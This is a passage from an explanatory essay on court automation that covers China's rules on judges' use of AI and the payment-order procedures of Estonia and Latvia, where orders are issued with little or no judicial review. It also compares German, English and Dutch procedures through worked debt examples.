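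### The Supreme People's Court's rules

The opinions of December 2022 limit judges' own use of AI. Article 5 forbids AI to decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the person who decides the case bears responsibility. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

Officials have repeated this position since. In the latest Supreme People's Court work report, AI remains auxiliary and judges alone carry judicial responsibility (Zhu, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026). That same month, Zhang Jun warned against relying too much on AI (Caixin Global, *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, 2026). Liu Guixiang, another judge of the court, named bias, lack of transparency and leaks of private information as risks (Yoo, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting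 courts*, 2025).

Article 5 gives only users the right to decline. When a judge drafts with a language model, the user is the judge, not Wang, so she probably has no right under Article 5 to a judgment written without the model. Judges may likewise be unable to decline the deviation warnings, because their supervisors are the users of that software. A judge who refuses the drafting tool can still set off a warning on a supervisor's screen.

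Article 6 requires courts to make the functions and limits of their AI systems understandable when they put them into use, and to let the responsible authorities test the systems. It does not require courts to say in a judgment that software drafted it, so Wang may not find out.

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026 set stricter rules for the parties. Their 24 articles mostly concern disputes about AI, such as cloned voices, price discrimination and accidents with self-driving cars, but they also include procedural rules, which the law firm Hunton (2026) summarises. A party who submits an AI-generated pleading, legal memo or case research must check its accuracy, disclose the use of AI and take responsibility for the content. Anyone who fabricates evidence with AI risks dismissal of the claim, a fine, detention or prosecution. If a party offers AI-generated content as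 evidence, the court should consider how that party worded the prompts and whether repeated tests give consistent results.

Together, the two documents set different rules for lawyers and judges who use language models. If Wang's lawyer drafts her defence with a language model, the lawyer has to tell the court. If the judge drafts the judgment with one, the 2022 opinions make the judge responsible for every word but don't require the judge to disclose it. Hunton's summary lists no such duty for judges in the 2026 opinions either. The difference can be defended, since a judge has no client to favour and a higher court can often review the judgment. But a losing party who knew that a model had written the reasons would know to check the citations, where Sprick's account of LawBench suggests the errors would be.

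### Consistency and discretion

Officials say the software reduces judges' workload and makes judgments more consistent. Chen reports that in 2022 Xu and his colleagues, who built the system, estimated that it had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third, and had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours and society over 300 billion yuan between 2019 and 2021. Much of the time citizens saved probably came from online filing and video hearings, as it did in Beijing, so the figure is little evidence of the value of drafting judgments with software. Judges are under pressure, however, and the Supreme People's Court again lists the shortage of judges among its main problems in its 2026 work report.

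Consistency is a stronger argument for the software. China's regions differ greatly in income and in the training of their officials, and a borrower in a poor county should not owe more penalty interest than one in Shanghai under the same contract. A judge in a small court who can see how others decided a question is less likely to get it wrong. The Supreme People's Court reports that in regions that had piloted its national platform for more than six months, appeals and requests to reopen cases were below the national average. It doesn't give the rates in those regions before the pilot, so they may already have been below average.

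Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, objects that such systems narrow judicial discretion, a judge's freedom to weigh the particulars of a case. According to The Decoder's summary of her argument in the journal *Law and Social Development*, she accepts that the technology may improve efficiency and fairness to some extent, but argues that it reduces the role of a judge's own experience and training and makes people dependent on it. She also warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

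Under the deviation formula, judges' discretion could shrink without anyone ordering it. If judges move their awards towards the average to avoid warnings, the spread *s* becomes smaller. Suppose it falls from 1 percentage point to half a point. A judge who departs from the average by 1.5 points used to get *z* = 1.5 and no warning, but now gets *z* = 3. As judges keep moving towards the average, the same departure gets a higher score, and the old average becomes in effect a rule that no legislator or higher court adopted. This is harmless if the average was right, but if most courts had been overlooking the banks' duty to explain a clause, the mistake would become harder to correct.

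Her warning about companies fits the Faxin model less well, because the Supreme People's Court's publishing house manages the project. A private firm, Modelbest, whose investors include Huawei and the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, helped to develop it. Sprick worries more about the state, because the model is marketed as having a "correct political orientation" and a judge with a politically sensitive case may be glad to place some of the responsibility on the software.

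Judges' freedom also depends on how much work it takes to disagree with the software. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in 2022 that judges had to explain in writing, for the case file, why they rejected the system's advice. The opinions that followed in December gave judges the right to decline the system's help and did not mention a written explanation. Requiring reasons can make a judge think before ignoring a relevant precedent. But the requirement is one-sided if a judge who accepts the advice writes nothing extra. At Shenzhen's 2025 average of about three cases per working day, even 15 minutes spent explaining a disagreement would be a strong reason to agree.

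## How Estonia's order for payment is produced

Chinese rules leave every judgment to a judge, however much of it software has drafted. Since 31 May 2014, Estonian law has allowed a court's information system to issue an order for payment of an undisputed debt automatically and without a signature, if software can verify the conditions for the order. A judge or an assistant judge (a court official who is not a judge) may also issue it. In 2022, however, the Ministry of Justice denied reports of a robot judge and explained that officials still ran the debt procedure.

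The rules are in chapter 49 (from § 481) of the *Code of Civil Procedure* (2022) of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. This version was in force at the end of 2022. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, an official guide for people seeking to recover debts in the EU, still gave the same ceiling, deadlines and grounds of appeal in January 2025.

### Which debts qualify

The procedure is for claims to a fixed sum of money under private law. The claim must come from a contract, except for certain motor insurance claims and debts that the debtor has acknowledged or otherwise agreed to pay. The debt must already be due and must not depend on something the creditor still has to do, so a shop cannot use the procedure to collect the price of a sofa it has not yet delivered. Compensation for non-financial harm is also excluded, so Tamm, the car owner in Net Group's example, could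 not use the procedure to claim money from the garage for his distress.

Two limits are purely arithmetical. If *P* is the original debt and *A* the total of interest, penalties and other additions, then

*P* + *A* ≤ €8,000 and *A* ≤ *P*.

Suppose a lender claims a debt of €3,000 and penalties of €3,500. The total is below the ceiling, but the procedure does not cover the €500 by which the penalties exceed the debt. The court then asks whether the lender will accept a proposal for €6,000. If the lender refuses or does not answer, the court rejects the whole petition.

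For consumer contracts, the yearly cost of the credit must also be within the legal maximum, and the agreed penalty rate for late payment must be no more than three times the statutory rate.

According to the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Seletuskiri* (2021), an explanatory memorandum to a bill, the ceiling was 100,000 kroons (about €6,391) from 2006 and €6,400 from 2011. It rose to €8,000 in 2022. The court checks claims in the same way whatever the sum.

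### The petition and the court's check

The creditor has to file electronically, either through the public E-toimik portal or over X-tee, the network that Estonian information systems use to exchange data. X-tee suits companies with many debtors, since their own software can send the petitions. All petitions go to one department of Pärnu County Court, in the town of Haapsalu.

A petition names the parties, separates the original debt from the additions, and briefly describes the facts. It also describes the evidence the creditor could produce in a lawsuit, but the creditor does not have to attach any of it. The creditor confirms that the debt is due and that they have met any obligation they owed in return. They also confirm that the information is honest and that they know deliberately lying to the court may be a crime.

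The court has ten working days to deal with the petition. It checks whether this kind of claim qualifies and whether the petition contains everything the code requires. If the petition has a defect that the creditor can evidently fix, the court sets a deadline for fixing it. A creditor cannot appeal against a rejection but can file again or bring an ordinary lawsuit.

The court does not check whether the creditor's account is true. In a 2011 analysis on the Supreme Court's website, Margit Vutt quotes the memorandum to the original code, under which the court grants the petition without checking whether the creditor has proved the claim. An early draft contained a modest plausibility test, under which the court would have assumed that everything in the petition was true and refused it if the claim was still wholly unjustified. The legislator dropped this clause.

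A small case shows the difference between proof and plausibility. A web designer writes that he emailed a shop owner an offer for a new website, that she never answered, and that she owes him €900. Silence does not normally count as acceptance, so on his own account she probably owes him nothing. The dropped clause would have stopped this petition without anyone examining evidence. Under the code as enacted, the petition states a sum, a due date, some facts and a piece of evidence (the email), which is all that a formal check covers. An official who read the description might well notice the problem, but a hopeless claim is not among the reasons § 483 lists for rejecting a petition.

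The threat of prosecution partly makes up for the lack of scrutiny, as does a newer and more practical sanction. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Justiitsministri 5. augusti 2015. a määruse nr 26 „Maksekäsu kiirmenetluse infosüsteemi asutamine* (2025), an amendment to the information system's statute, lets the ministry cut off a company's access over X-tee for three years if the company has used it to submit false or incomplete data. This would hurt a debt collector that files thousands of petitions, although the regulation leaves the public portal open. Both sanctions depend on somebody discovering the false statement, and the debtor is best placed to do so.

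Creditors use the procedure very frequently against consumers, according to Kalamees and Sein's *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure*, which describes it as highly formal and usually lacking any substantial assessment of evidence. The UCTD is the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which is hard to apply through a form with fields for sums and dates. Estonian courts have since stopped processing payment order petitions over consumer credit, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*.

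### The proposal for payment and the objection

If the petition passes, the court makes a proposal for payment, which is not yet an order. It repeats the creditor's details and asks the debtor either to pay the debt, interest and costs within 15 days or to tell the court in that time how much of the claim the debtor disputes. A debtor served abroad has 30 days. The proposal must also explain that the court has not examined in depth whether the creditor is entitled to the money, and that silence may lead to an enforceable order.

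These explanations are important because they tell a debtor who reads to the end that nobody has considered the matter. A court letter that names a sum looks much like a judgment, and a debtor who believes a judge has already considered the matter has less reason to object.

The court serves the proposal with an objection form. It may not serve an individual by public announcement, meaning a published notice that the person is presumed to have seen. If it cannot reach an individual debtor within a reasonable time, it ends the case or passes it to the ordinary procedure, whichever the creditor chose in the petition. These rules prevent an order against a person whom the court never tried to reach directly. The debtor may still not receive the proposal personally, because the code accepts some forms of service other than personal and electronic delivery.

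The debtor can object on the form or in any other writing, and does not have to give reasons. After an objection, the case either ends or continues as an ordinary lawsuit, depending on which the creditor asked for. The debtor can also object to only part of the claim. If the debtor admits €300 of €900, the court that takes over the case orders payment of the €300 and hears the dispute about the other €600.

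The code also covers debtors who admit the debt but cannot pay it. Debtor and creditor can ask the court to approve a schedule of instalments along with the order. If they cannot agree on a schedule and the debtor has said in an objection that they cannot pay, the case goes to the ordinary procedure, even though nobody disputes the debt.

### The order and the grounds for challenging it

If a debtor neither pays nor objects in time, the court issues an order for the full amount in the proposal. It can write the order in a simplified form, as an inscription on the proposal. The creditor can have the order enforced immediately, even if the court has not served it on the debtor, so the debtor may first learn of it when their bank account is frozen.

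The debtor has 15 days after service of the order to appeal, or 30 days if the service took place abroad. Unlike the proposal, the order may reach an individual by public announcement, and the 30 days for appealing then run from the day the debtor learned of the order or its enforcement. The appeal must rest on one of three grounds:

1. The proposal did not arrive in time, through no fault of the debtor. This ground is closed to debtors who received the proposal electronically or signed for it in person.
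2. The debtor could not object for a valid reason outside the debtor's control, such as a serious illness.
3. The procedure was not available for this claim, the court seriously violated its rules, or the claim is evidently unfounded.

The shop owner who never answered the web designer's email could use the third ground. Under the e-Justice guide, a claim is clearly groundless if the facts in the petition could not legally justify it. This is close to the plausibility test that the legislator had dropped. In effect, the court now applies that test at the end of the procedure instead of the start, and only if the debtor appeals. By then enforcement may have begun, though the court can suspend it.

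In an appeal on these grounds, the judge first considers whether something went wrong badly enough to reopen the matter, not whether the debtor owes the money. Someone who received the proposal, ignored it and later decided that the work had been poor would probably lose. If the appeal succeeds, the court sets the order aside and either ends the case or starts ordinary proceedings, in which a judge hears both sides. A circuit court's decision on such an appeal is final.

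### A €900 invoice

Suppose the garage that serviced Tamm's car sends him an invoice for €900, and he does not pay it. The garage files a petition and asks for the case to continue as a lawsuit if he objects. From 2022 the minimum court fee for this was €65, according to the law firm NJORD's *Uuest aastast on võimalik maksekäsu kiirmenetluses lahendada suuremaid nõudeid*. Assume that the garage pays the minimum and claims no interest. The code adds a flat €20 for the creditor's other costs, so the proposal asks Tamm for

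€900 + €65 + €20 = €985.

The fee may be higher now. In 2026 the Riigikogu passed an act to speed up court proceedings. While it was still a bill, Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reported in *Eelnõu üritab venima kippuvat kohtupidamist kiiremaks muuta* that it would raise court fees by 50%. That would raise the minimum fee to €97.50 and the total to €1,017.50.

If the day of the petition is day 0, the court should make its proposal by day 14, since ten working days are two weeks. If Tamm receives it electronically on day 16, he can pay or object until the end of day 31.

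If Tamm stays silent, the court can make the order from day 32, and the garage can enforce it immediately. Nobody at the court will have seen the invoice or the car. If he receives the order on day 35, he can appeal until day 50, but he has no good ground. The proposal reached him, he was healthy, and the claim falls within the procedure. His complaint that the mechanic left the engine without oil might be a complete defence to the invoice, but it does not make the claim *evidently* unfounded, because proving it would take a witness or an expert.

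The garage had to confirm that it had performed its side of the contract, and it may have done so honestly, because its manager may believe that a service with a mistake in it still counts as performance. The whole dispute is about whether it does, but on that question the petition contains only the garage's confirmation.

If Tamm instead writes "I object" on day 20, the €985 order is never issued. The Haapsalu department informs the garage and transfers the case to the court named in the garage's petition. That court gives the garage 14 days to submit its claim with reasons, and rejects the claim if the garage misses the deadline. Otherwise, the court sets Tamm a deadline for his defence, and a judge eventually has to establish what happened to the oil. For the limitation period, the lawsuit counts as filed on day 0, so the garage loses no rights by trying the faster procedure first.

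The creditor loses time when a debtor objects. ERR reports, citing the memorandum to the same bill, that the average civil case at first instance took 34% longer in 2025 than in 2020. A debtor with no defence can send the creditor into these slower proceedings with a two-word objection. The code allows this to protect people like Tamm, who would otherwise have to argue their case in 15 days, perhaps without a lawyer. It also lets the debtor withdraw the objection before responding to the lawsuit, in which case the quick procedure resumes.

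The garage could also have asked for the case to end if Tamm objected, which makes sense for a creditor who would not go to court over €900. Tamm's two-word objection would then probably have ended the dispute in his favour, without a judge deciding that he was right.

### Who makes the order

Under section 489² of the Riigikogu's code, an assistant judge may make the proposal, the order for payment or any other order in the procedure. The information system may make the same orders fully automatically if software can check whether the conditions for them are met.

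The condition is easy to satisfy for the final order. Let *s* be the day of service and *t* today's date. For a debtor in Estonia, a program needs to establish that

*t* − *s* > 15, that the file contains no objection, and that the creditor has reported no payment.

Under § 489³, the information system holds all the documents in the procedure and a record of every step, so the program can look them up. The program follows simple rules and will apply the deadline more reliably than a tired official.

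The software cannot establish whether its records are complete. If Tamm paid the garage in cash on day 25 and the garage forgot to tell the court, the database would contain no payment and the order would still go out. The same limit applies to the initial check. Software can add up the sums and look up a bankruptcy in a register, but it cannot verify that the garage performed its side of the contract, only that the petition contains a confirmation that it did.

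An official is in nearly the same position, however, because the evidence is not attached and there is no invoice or bank statement to check against the claim. Replacing the official with software therefore matters less here than it would in a disputed case. A person can still notice things that no rule anticipated, such as an address that looks wrong or a petition that undermines its own claim, like the web designer's. How much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the description of the facts, which the code does not require.

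Accounts of what happens in practice seem to contradict each other because they describe different things. Härmand, the Estonian judge who described the procedure in 2023, called it semi-automated and also wrote of computer-generated orders. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) calls it fully digitalised, meaning that the documents and communication are electronic, not that software makes the decisions. In 2022, nearly eight years after the code began to permit automated orders, officials still ran the procedure and the ministry treated full automation as something for the future.

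People therefore probably supervised the procedure without necessarily assessing each claim. An official may have checked Tamm's address and left the rest to the software. A person would then have been involved in a step that determines whether he could defend himself, but not in deciding whether he owed €900. "Semi-automated" is a fair description of the office's work, but the decision about the debt itself would have been almost fully automated.

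An official's involvement doesn't make the order for payment a judge's decision either. Estonia's Supreme Court has set constitutional limits on what assistant judges may do. In June 2014, less than four weeks after the automation clause took effect, the court struck down their power to determine the costs of civil cases.

Control over the software is separate from the power to sign orders. Under § 489³, the Ministry of Justice is the controller of the information system, the courts process data in it, and the minister may issue regulations on how it operates. A minister cannot tell a judge how to decide Tamm's case, but if the system issued orders by itself, a change to one of its checks would affect every debtor at once, and a ministry would be responsible for the system that applied it. The risk is small as long as the checks concern dates and sums fixed by the Code of Civil Procedure.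 It would grow if the software started to assess whether a claim was plausible. ERR reports that the 2026 bill was to make the lower courts, which the ministry had administered, an independent institution with its own administrative service. That institution would at least be a natural place to move such a system.

### Child maintenance

One variant of the procedure, which lets a child claim monthly maintenance from a parent who lives elsewhere, is harder to automate. The claim can be up to one and a half times a base amount in the Family Law Act. The first condition is that the child's birth record names the debtor as a parent, which software could check in a register.

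Unlike Tamm, the parent must give reasons for objecting, and only six grounds are allowed. They include that he is not the child's parent, that he lives with the child and contributes, that he has already paid, and that the amount is wrong. If he says he cannot afford the sum, he must attach a statement of his income and property, with evidence. If the objection falls outside the list or is not substantiated, the court issues the order anyway.

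Somebody therefore has to judge whether the objection is good enough. Suppose a father writes that he has been paying in cash and attaches a photograph of a handwritten note from the mother. A program can establish that he ticked "already paid" and uploaded a file, but a person has to look at the file to judge whether it supports his claim, and that judgment decides whether he gets a hearing. In the €900 case, a machine can handle the objection safely because the single word "no" is enough. The more the law demands from an objection, the more of the original dispute has to be examined at a step that was supposed to avoid it.

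### Volume and the use of AI

The ministry counted 45,566 petitions in 2020, about half of all civil cases. That is about 180 per working day for the department in Haapsalu. If an official spent ten minutes on each, a day's petitions would take 30 hours, the work of almost four people. The department could manage that, but it would have to be much larger if officials also examined invoices and contracts.

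The share of civil cases handled through the procedure is a poor measure of how much judging it replaces, because an unpaid phone bill and a three-year dispute over a building each count as one case. Many of the debts would probably never have reached a judge if creditors had had to bring a full lawsuit.

ERR reports that there were 12% more civil cases in 2025 than in 2020, and that they made up 66% of all court cases. Orders for payment may not have grown at the same rate. The end of processing for consumer credit should reduce their number. The size of the reduction depends on the share of petitions that concerned such credit.

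A rule-based system can fill in a payment order and count 15 days without AI. In June 2026 the chair of a court in Tallinn said that Estonian courts do not use AI to draft decisions, which is consistent with a rule-based system generating thousands of payment orders. The bill of the same year provides for a different use of AI, writing the minutes of hearings.

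## Court orders issued without a judge in Latvia and elsewhere

Estonian law has let a computer issue payment orders since 2014, but officials were still running the procedure years later. Latvia went further on 21 May 2026, when its parliament, the Saeima, amended the Civil Procedure Law to let courts decide simple debt claims automatically, "without individual assessment by a judge in each case" (Saeima, *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated*, 2026). The change took effect on 1 July.

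The amendments apply to the warning procedure, Latvia's version of the order for payment, which uses a warning where Estonia's version uses a proposal for payment. The European e-Justice Portal's *Eiropas maksājuma rīkojums* lists it next to another Latvian procedure, which covers debts such as those secured by a registered mortgage. The warning procedure is for debts of up to €15,000 that a document such as a contract or an invoice can prove, and it excludes debts for which several people are jointly liable.

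The orders are fully automated in the strict sense. In *Urgent*, an October 2025 email from Latvia's Ministry of Justice to its Estonian counterpart, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) explained that neither a judge nor any other person would make them.

Some of the press also said the system used artificial intelligence. The Latvian news site bb.lv wrote in *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026) that neural networks had taken over debt collection. But the tasks in the official descriptions don't require a neural network, since a rule-based system can compare names with public registers, check dates and select the order that matches the debtor's reply. The OECD's *Efektīvas strīdu izšķiršanas tiešsaistē attīstība Latvijā*, a study of online dispute resolution in Latvia, mentions AI only as one option for increasing automation.

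### From application to order

Suppose a gym in Riga claims €600 in unpaid fees from a former member, Anna Ozola. It has to file through e-lieta, the courts' online portal. Tiesu administrācija, the agency that administers Latvia's courts, explains the new steps in *Par automatizācijas procesu saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā* (2026). The gym enters Ozola's name and personal code, and the software looks up her address in the official register.

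The gym can add interest and a contractual penalty. Under the limits that press.lv's *Взыскание долга через суд по упрощённой процедуре* gave in May 2026, the ceiling of €15,000 applies to the original debt *P*. The penalty may be at most 10% of *P*, and the interest at most *P* itself. The largest possible claim, before costs, is therefore

*P* + 0.1*P* + *P* = 2.1*P*,

or €1,260 for the gym and €31,500 at the ceiling. Estonia's limit of €8,000 includes the additions, so the difference between the two countries is larger than the headline figures suggest.

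The agency also shortened the form. Tiesu administrācija's *Pieteikums par saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā izmaiņas Iepriekš un tagad*, a comparison of the old and new versions, shows that the agency removed the free-text field from the part about the grounds of the claim. The gym now selects either a debt based on a document or a debt for the statutory use of someone else's land. It enters the dates the debt arose and fell due, and the software rejects the form if the first date is later than the second. The gym does not have to attach the contract.

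Fixed fields are easy to process, but they make a hopeless claim harder to detect. The Estonian web designer who took a customer's silence for acceptance had to describe what had happened, and an official might have read his description. In Latvia, he could select "based on a document", identify his own email as the document and enter two dates in the right order, and his claim would pass.

Two further changes concern repeated claims. According to bb.lv, some creditors filed the same application again after the debtor objected, presumably hoping the debtor would miss the second warning. The gym must now confirm that no court has already closed the same claim because of Ozola's objection. It also pays the court fee online when it files. According to BDO's *Legislation Newsletter* (2026), this fee counts towards the cost of a later lawsuit, but a fee for a repeated application does not. A creditor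 who files again anyway therefore loses the second fee, though the debtor still has to object again.

The software then checks the debtor's data and rejects the application if the name and code do not match, if Ozola has died or has limited legal capacity, or if she has no declared address. It also rejects an application against a company that has been struck off the register. Judges used to write a reasoned refusal in such cases, but now the creditor sees a status message on the portal. The creditor loses little from this change, because they can correct a typing error or bring an ordinary lawsuit.

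If the application passes, Ozola receives the warning and can choose one of four replies:

1. She admits the whole debt.
2. She denies it.
3. She has already paid, and attaches a document to prove it.
4. She admits part of it, and states how much.

The system generates the decision from the reply and certifies it with a qualified electronic seal, which is an institution's equivalent of an electronic signature. The decision binds the parties without a judge's signature. If Ozola denies the debt, even without giving reasons, the procedure ends and the gym has to sue. If she does not reply, the order for the debt and the costs follows within seven days of the deadline, and the gym can take it to a bailiff.

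The third reply is the hardest to automate because a program cannot judge what an uploaded file proves. The Estonian father's note about cash payments raises the same problem. If any attachment is enough to end the procedure, she is safe and the gym can still sue. If the court wants to check whether the receipt is genuine, a person has to look at it, and the decision is no longer fully automated.

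In the fourth reply, the debtor admits only part of the claim. Under the earlier case law of Augstākā tiesa, Latvia's Supreme Court, the judge ordered payment of the admitted part if the creditor agreed, and the creditor could sue for the rest. Software can easily follow this rule, as long as it asks the creditor first.

To reply online, Ozola needs one of the state's electronic signature tools. Smart-ID, another common way of logging in, does not open the form. She can also reply by email, by post or in person, but if her reply reaches the courthouse and isn't entered into the system before the deadline, the program will find no objection and issue the order. The portal also rejects a second reply, so someone who clicks "I admit the whole debt" by mistake would have to contact the court quickly to correct it.

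### Silence and the posted warning

The outcome depends on whether Ozola's silence means that she accepts the debt. Latvian courts used to be strict about this. In August 2012 Latvia's Supreme Court (Augstākā tiesa) ruled that if a debtor had not received the warning personally, the judge had no basis to grant the application and had to leave it unexamined.

Latvia ended that protection before it took judges out of the procedure. Since 1 April 2025 the court has sent the warning to the debtor's official electronic address or, where that is impossible, by registered letter to the declared home address. The procedure continues once the warning is sent, even if nobody signs for the letter or collects it from the post office. If Ozola has moved to Ireland without changing her declared address, the warning goes to her old flat and she loses by default.

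For a debtor like her, the 2025 change probably matters more than the 2026 one. Previously, a judge had to look for a signature on the receipt and could stop a case if there was none. Once the law made posting sufficient, the judge no longer had to look for a signature, and a program could do the check as well as a person. The easier rule may also be one reason why creditors use the procedure so much more. Citing the Ministry of Justice, bb.lv reports more than 205,000 applications in 2025, about one for every nine inhabitants and two and a half times as many as in 2023.

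The longer deadline solves part of the problem. Under the old rule, Ozola had 14 days to reply, but a registered letter could wait at the post office for up to 30 days, so a person who collected it in the last week had already missed the deadline. She now has 30 days from the date the warning counts as delivered. This helps people who were on holiday or slow to visit the post office, but it does little for someone who collects the letter on the final day and nothing for someone who never sees it. Looking up the address automatically also helps, because an official address is usually more reliable than one from an old gym contract.

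An objection from the Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development also concerned delivery. In *Atzinumi 25-TA-2525* (2025), the ministry criticised a clause in the bill under which a debtor who replies on the portal also agrees to communicate with the court there. It argued that people who have activated an official electronic address expect all official documents to arrive at that address, and said it was already receiving complaints about authorities that did not do this. It wanted the court to send every document to both the portal and the official address, unless the person had declined the second copy.

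The objection is practical and sound. If Ozola admits owing €200 on the portal and never logs in again, an order for that sum could sit there unseen until the time to challenge it runs out. A second copy would cost the court almost nothing. The two ministries had not settled the point by 27 November 2025.

### The ministry's justification

The Ministry of Justice gave two reasons for the law, and the parliament's accounts of them changed as the bill advanced. In February, Saeima's *Plāno pilnībā automatizēt daļu no parādu piedziņas lietām tiesās* reported that courts would decide "without a judge's involvement" because judges already followed a set algorithm and the cases contained no real dispute. By May, Saeima's *Plāno ieviest automatizētu lēmumu pieņemšanu daļā vienkāršo parādu piedziņas lietu* (2026) referred to criteria clearly defined in law instead of an algorithm, and described the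 cases as those without a dispute or those in which the debtor had the opportunity to create one by objecting in time.

The later version is more accurate because Ozola's silence does not prove that she has no defence. The justification is therefore that she had an opportunity to object, which depends on the warning reaching her.

The argument about fixed criteria is stronger. Under the previous rules, a judge had seven days to consider the application and did not examine whether the claim was justified. Like the Estonian officials, the judge had no contract in the file, so the debtor loses little when a program applies the same conditions. Automation also saves judges time. If each file took five minutes, 205,000 applications would take about 17,000 hours a year, the full-time work of eight or nine judges. The ministry wants judges to spend that time on more complex civil cases.

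Even when a program applies the same criteria as a judge, a fault in it, such as counting the 30 days from too early a date, would affect every debtor at once, as it would in Estonia. But a court that discovers the fault can search its records for everyone affected, which is much harder when many judges have each made different mistakes.

### Correcting a wrong order

The ministry was already thinking about such mistakes when it wrote to Estonia. Rieksta-Liepiņa passed on three questions from the department drafting the law: whether Estonia had any rules on the procedure outside its Code of Civil Procedure, whether it knew of any order that the system had generated wrongly, and, if so, whether the appeal was the same as in other proceedings. Estonia's public document register lists the letter but no answer. The Estonian code provides part of the answer, because its three grounds of appeal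 apply to every payment order, whether a person or a program issued it. A debtor would have to argue that a faulty program amounted to a serious violation of the rules.

Latvian law expressly allows the court to correct errors in an automated decision, either on its own initiative or when a party applies. The power to act without an application is valuable because people who never received a warning are unlikely to complain.

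Whether a procedure for correcting automated decisions would help Ozola depends on what counts as an error. If her written objection arrived on day 28 and the system ordered payment anyway, the decision is plainly faulty and a correction should be enough. But if she had cancelled her membership before the fees fell due and did not object to the claim, the program correctly applied the law on debtors who do not respond. The mistake is then in the gym's claim, which the procedure probably does not cover.

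Ozola would then have to sue the gym. According to press.lv, a debtor who missed the deadline has three months from the day the court sent the decision to challenge the claim in an ordinary lawsuit, and can ask the court to suspend enforcement during that case. BDO's list of the main amendments includes no change to this. A human judge would consider the facts and the law for the first time, and Ozola would not have to justify missing the deadline. In this respect she is better off than Tamm, the Estonian car owner, who could appeal only on limited grounds. But she now has to draft a claim and start a case herself, whereas before the order she could have stopped the gym with one click.

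It is too early to say how often this happens. At the 2025 rate, about 50,000 applications would have arrived between July and September 2026. The first orders against debtors who did not respond are unlikely to have gone out before August, so those debtors have until November to sue. The July accounts from BDO and bb.lv describe the rules but give no results.

### Germany, England and the Netherlands

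Germany has processed payment orders by machine since the 1980s, and its Code of Civil Procedure expressly permits this. The responsible person is normally a *Rechtspfleger*, a trained court officer who is not a judge, but software handles the routine applications and refers irregular ones to staff. The documents carry the court's seal but no signature. There is no upper limit on the claim. The court first issues a payment order, which must state that nobody has examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. If the debtor does not object, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, and the debtor then has another two weeks to object without giving reasons. An objection at that stage brings the case before a judge, who decides it afresh.

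Until 1977, German courts checked whether the creditor's own account could justify the claim. The legislature dropped this step, partly to make machine processing possible, and left only a formal check. Some lenders then used the procedure to collect on extortionate loans that a judge would have refused to enforce. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice allowed borrowers to resist enforcement in such cases, even after the deadlines had passed, if the lender could have known that an ordinary lawsuit would fail. The legislature later excluded consumer loans with very high interest rates from the procedure. Software can apply this exclusion because it compares one number with another.

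England has no separate payment order, so a creditor who uses Money Claim Online, a court service for claims of less than £100,000, starts an ordinary lawsuit. The defendant has 14 days after service to respond, or 28 if they acknowledge the claim. If they don't respond, the claimant can request a default judgment. For a fixed sum, this is an administrative step in which a court officer or the online system checks that the deadline has passed. No judge considers whether the debt exists. England has no population register to supply the defendant's address, so the papers may validly go to their last known home. A judge must set the judgment aside if the court entered it too early. Otherwise the defendant must show a real prospect of defending the claim, or some other good reason, and the judge will consider how promptly the defendant applied.

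Despite its name, the Dutch e-Court was a private arbitration service. It was founded around 2010, and health insurers used it to collect unpaid premiums from many customers. The insurers' standard terms sent disputes to e-Court, although a customer had a month to choose the state court instead. Software prepared the decision and an arbitrator formally issued it. A bailiff could enforce the decision only after a district court had made a limited check and given permission. In January 2018 journalists and debt advisers reported that many customers did not understand that they could choose the state court, and that outsiders could not see how e-Court reached its decisions. The courts put e-Court's requests for permission on hold and planned to ask the Dutch Supreme Court about the procedure. Insurers had little use for decisions that could not be enforced, and e-Court stopped taking cases.

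The state systems all let a debtor object easily before the order is issued. They differ more in what a debtor who stayed silent must do to get a judge afterwards. In Germany the debtor only has to object, in England show an arguable defence, in Estonia show one of three grounds, and in Latvia file a new lawsuit.

| System | Value limit | What the system checks | Who decides | How the debtor reaches a judge |
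|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia, warning procedure (since July 2026) | €15,000 | Register data, dates, fee and the creditor's confirmations | Software | Objects within 30 days, and the creditor must then sue; after the order, sues the creditor within three months |
| Estonia, order for payment | €8,000, including additions | Type of claim, completeness and sums | Judge or assistant judge; the law also permits software | Objects within 15 days, and the case continues if the creditor chose that; after the order, appeals on one of three grounds |
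| Germany, payment order | None | Type of claim and completeness | Software, with a court officer for irregular cases | Objects within two weeks; after the enforcement order, objects again within two weeks |
| England, default judgment in Money Claim Online | Under £100,000 | Whether the time to respond has passed | Court officer or online system, at the claimant's request | Files a defence within 14 or 28 days; after judgment, applies to have it set aside |
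| Netherlands, e-Court (until 2018) | None in arbitration law | The claimant's file | Arbitrator, from a decision that software prepared | Chooses the state court within a month; otherwise only the limited check before enforcement |

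## Claims that a formal check cannot decide

A formal check works well when the outcome depends only on what a court can read off a form, such as the sum, the due date and the type of claim. Under EU law, unfair terms in a consumer loan do not bind the borrower, and the lender must have assessed whether the borrower could repay. A court cannot check either point from a petition for an order for payment. In 2025, apparently in the spring, Estonia's courts largely stopped processing such petitions for consumer credit.

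### Why the Estonian courts stopped

Kai Härmand, the judge who had called the payment procedure semi-automated, heads the civil division of Harju County Court in Tallinn. In ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, she explained why the courts stopped. In consumer credit cases, the court must check whether the lender followed the principles of responsible lending. In a lawsuit, the judge compares the alleged facts with the evidence, but the payment procedure does not allow this. Härmand said that lenders were giving loans to people who should not have received them, and that by issuing the orders "we're just creating more debtors".

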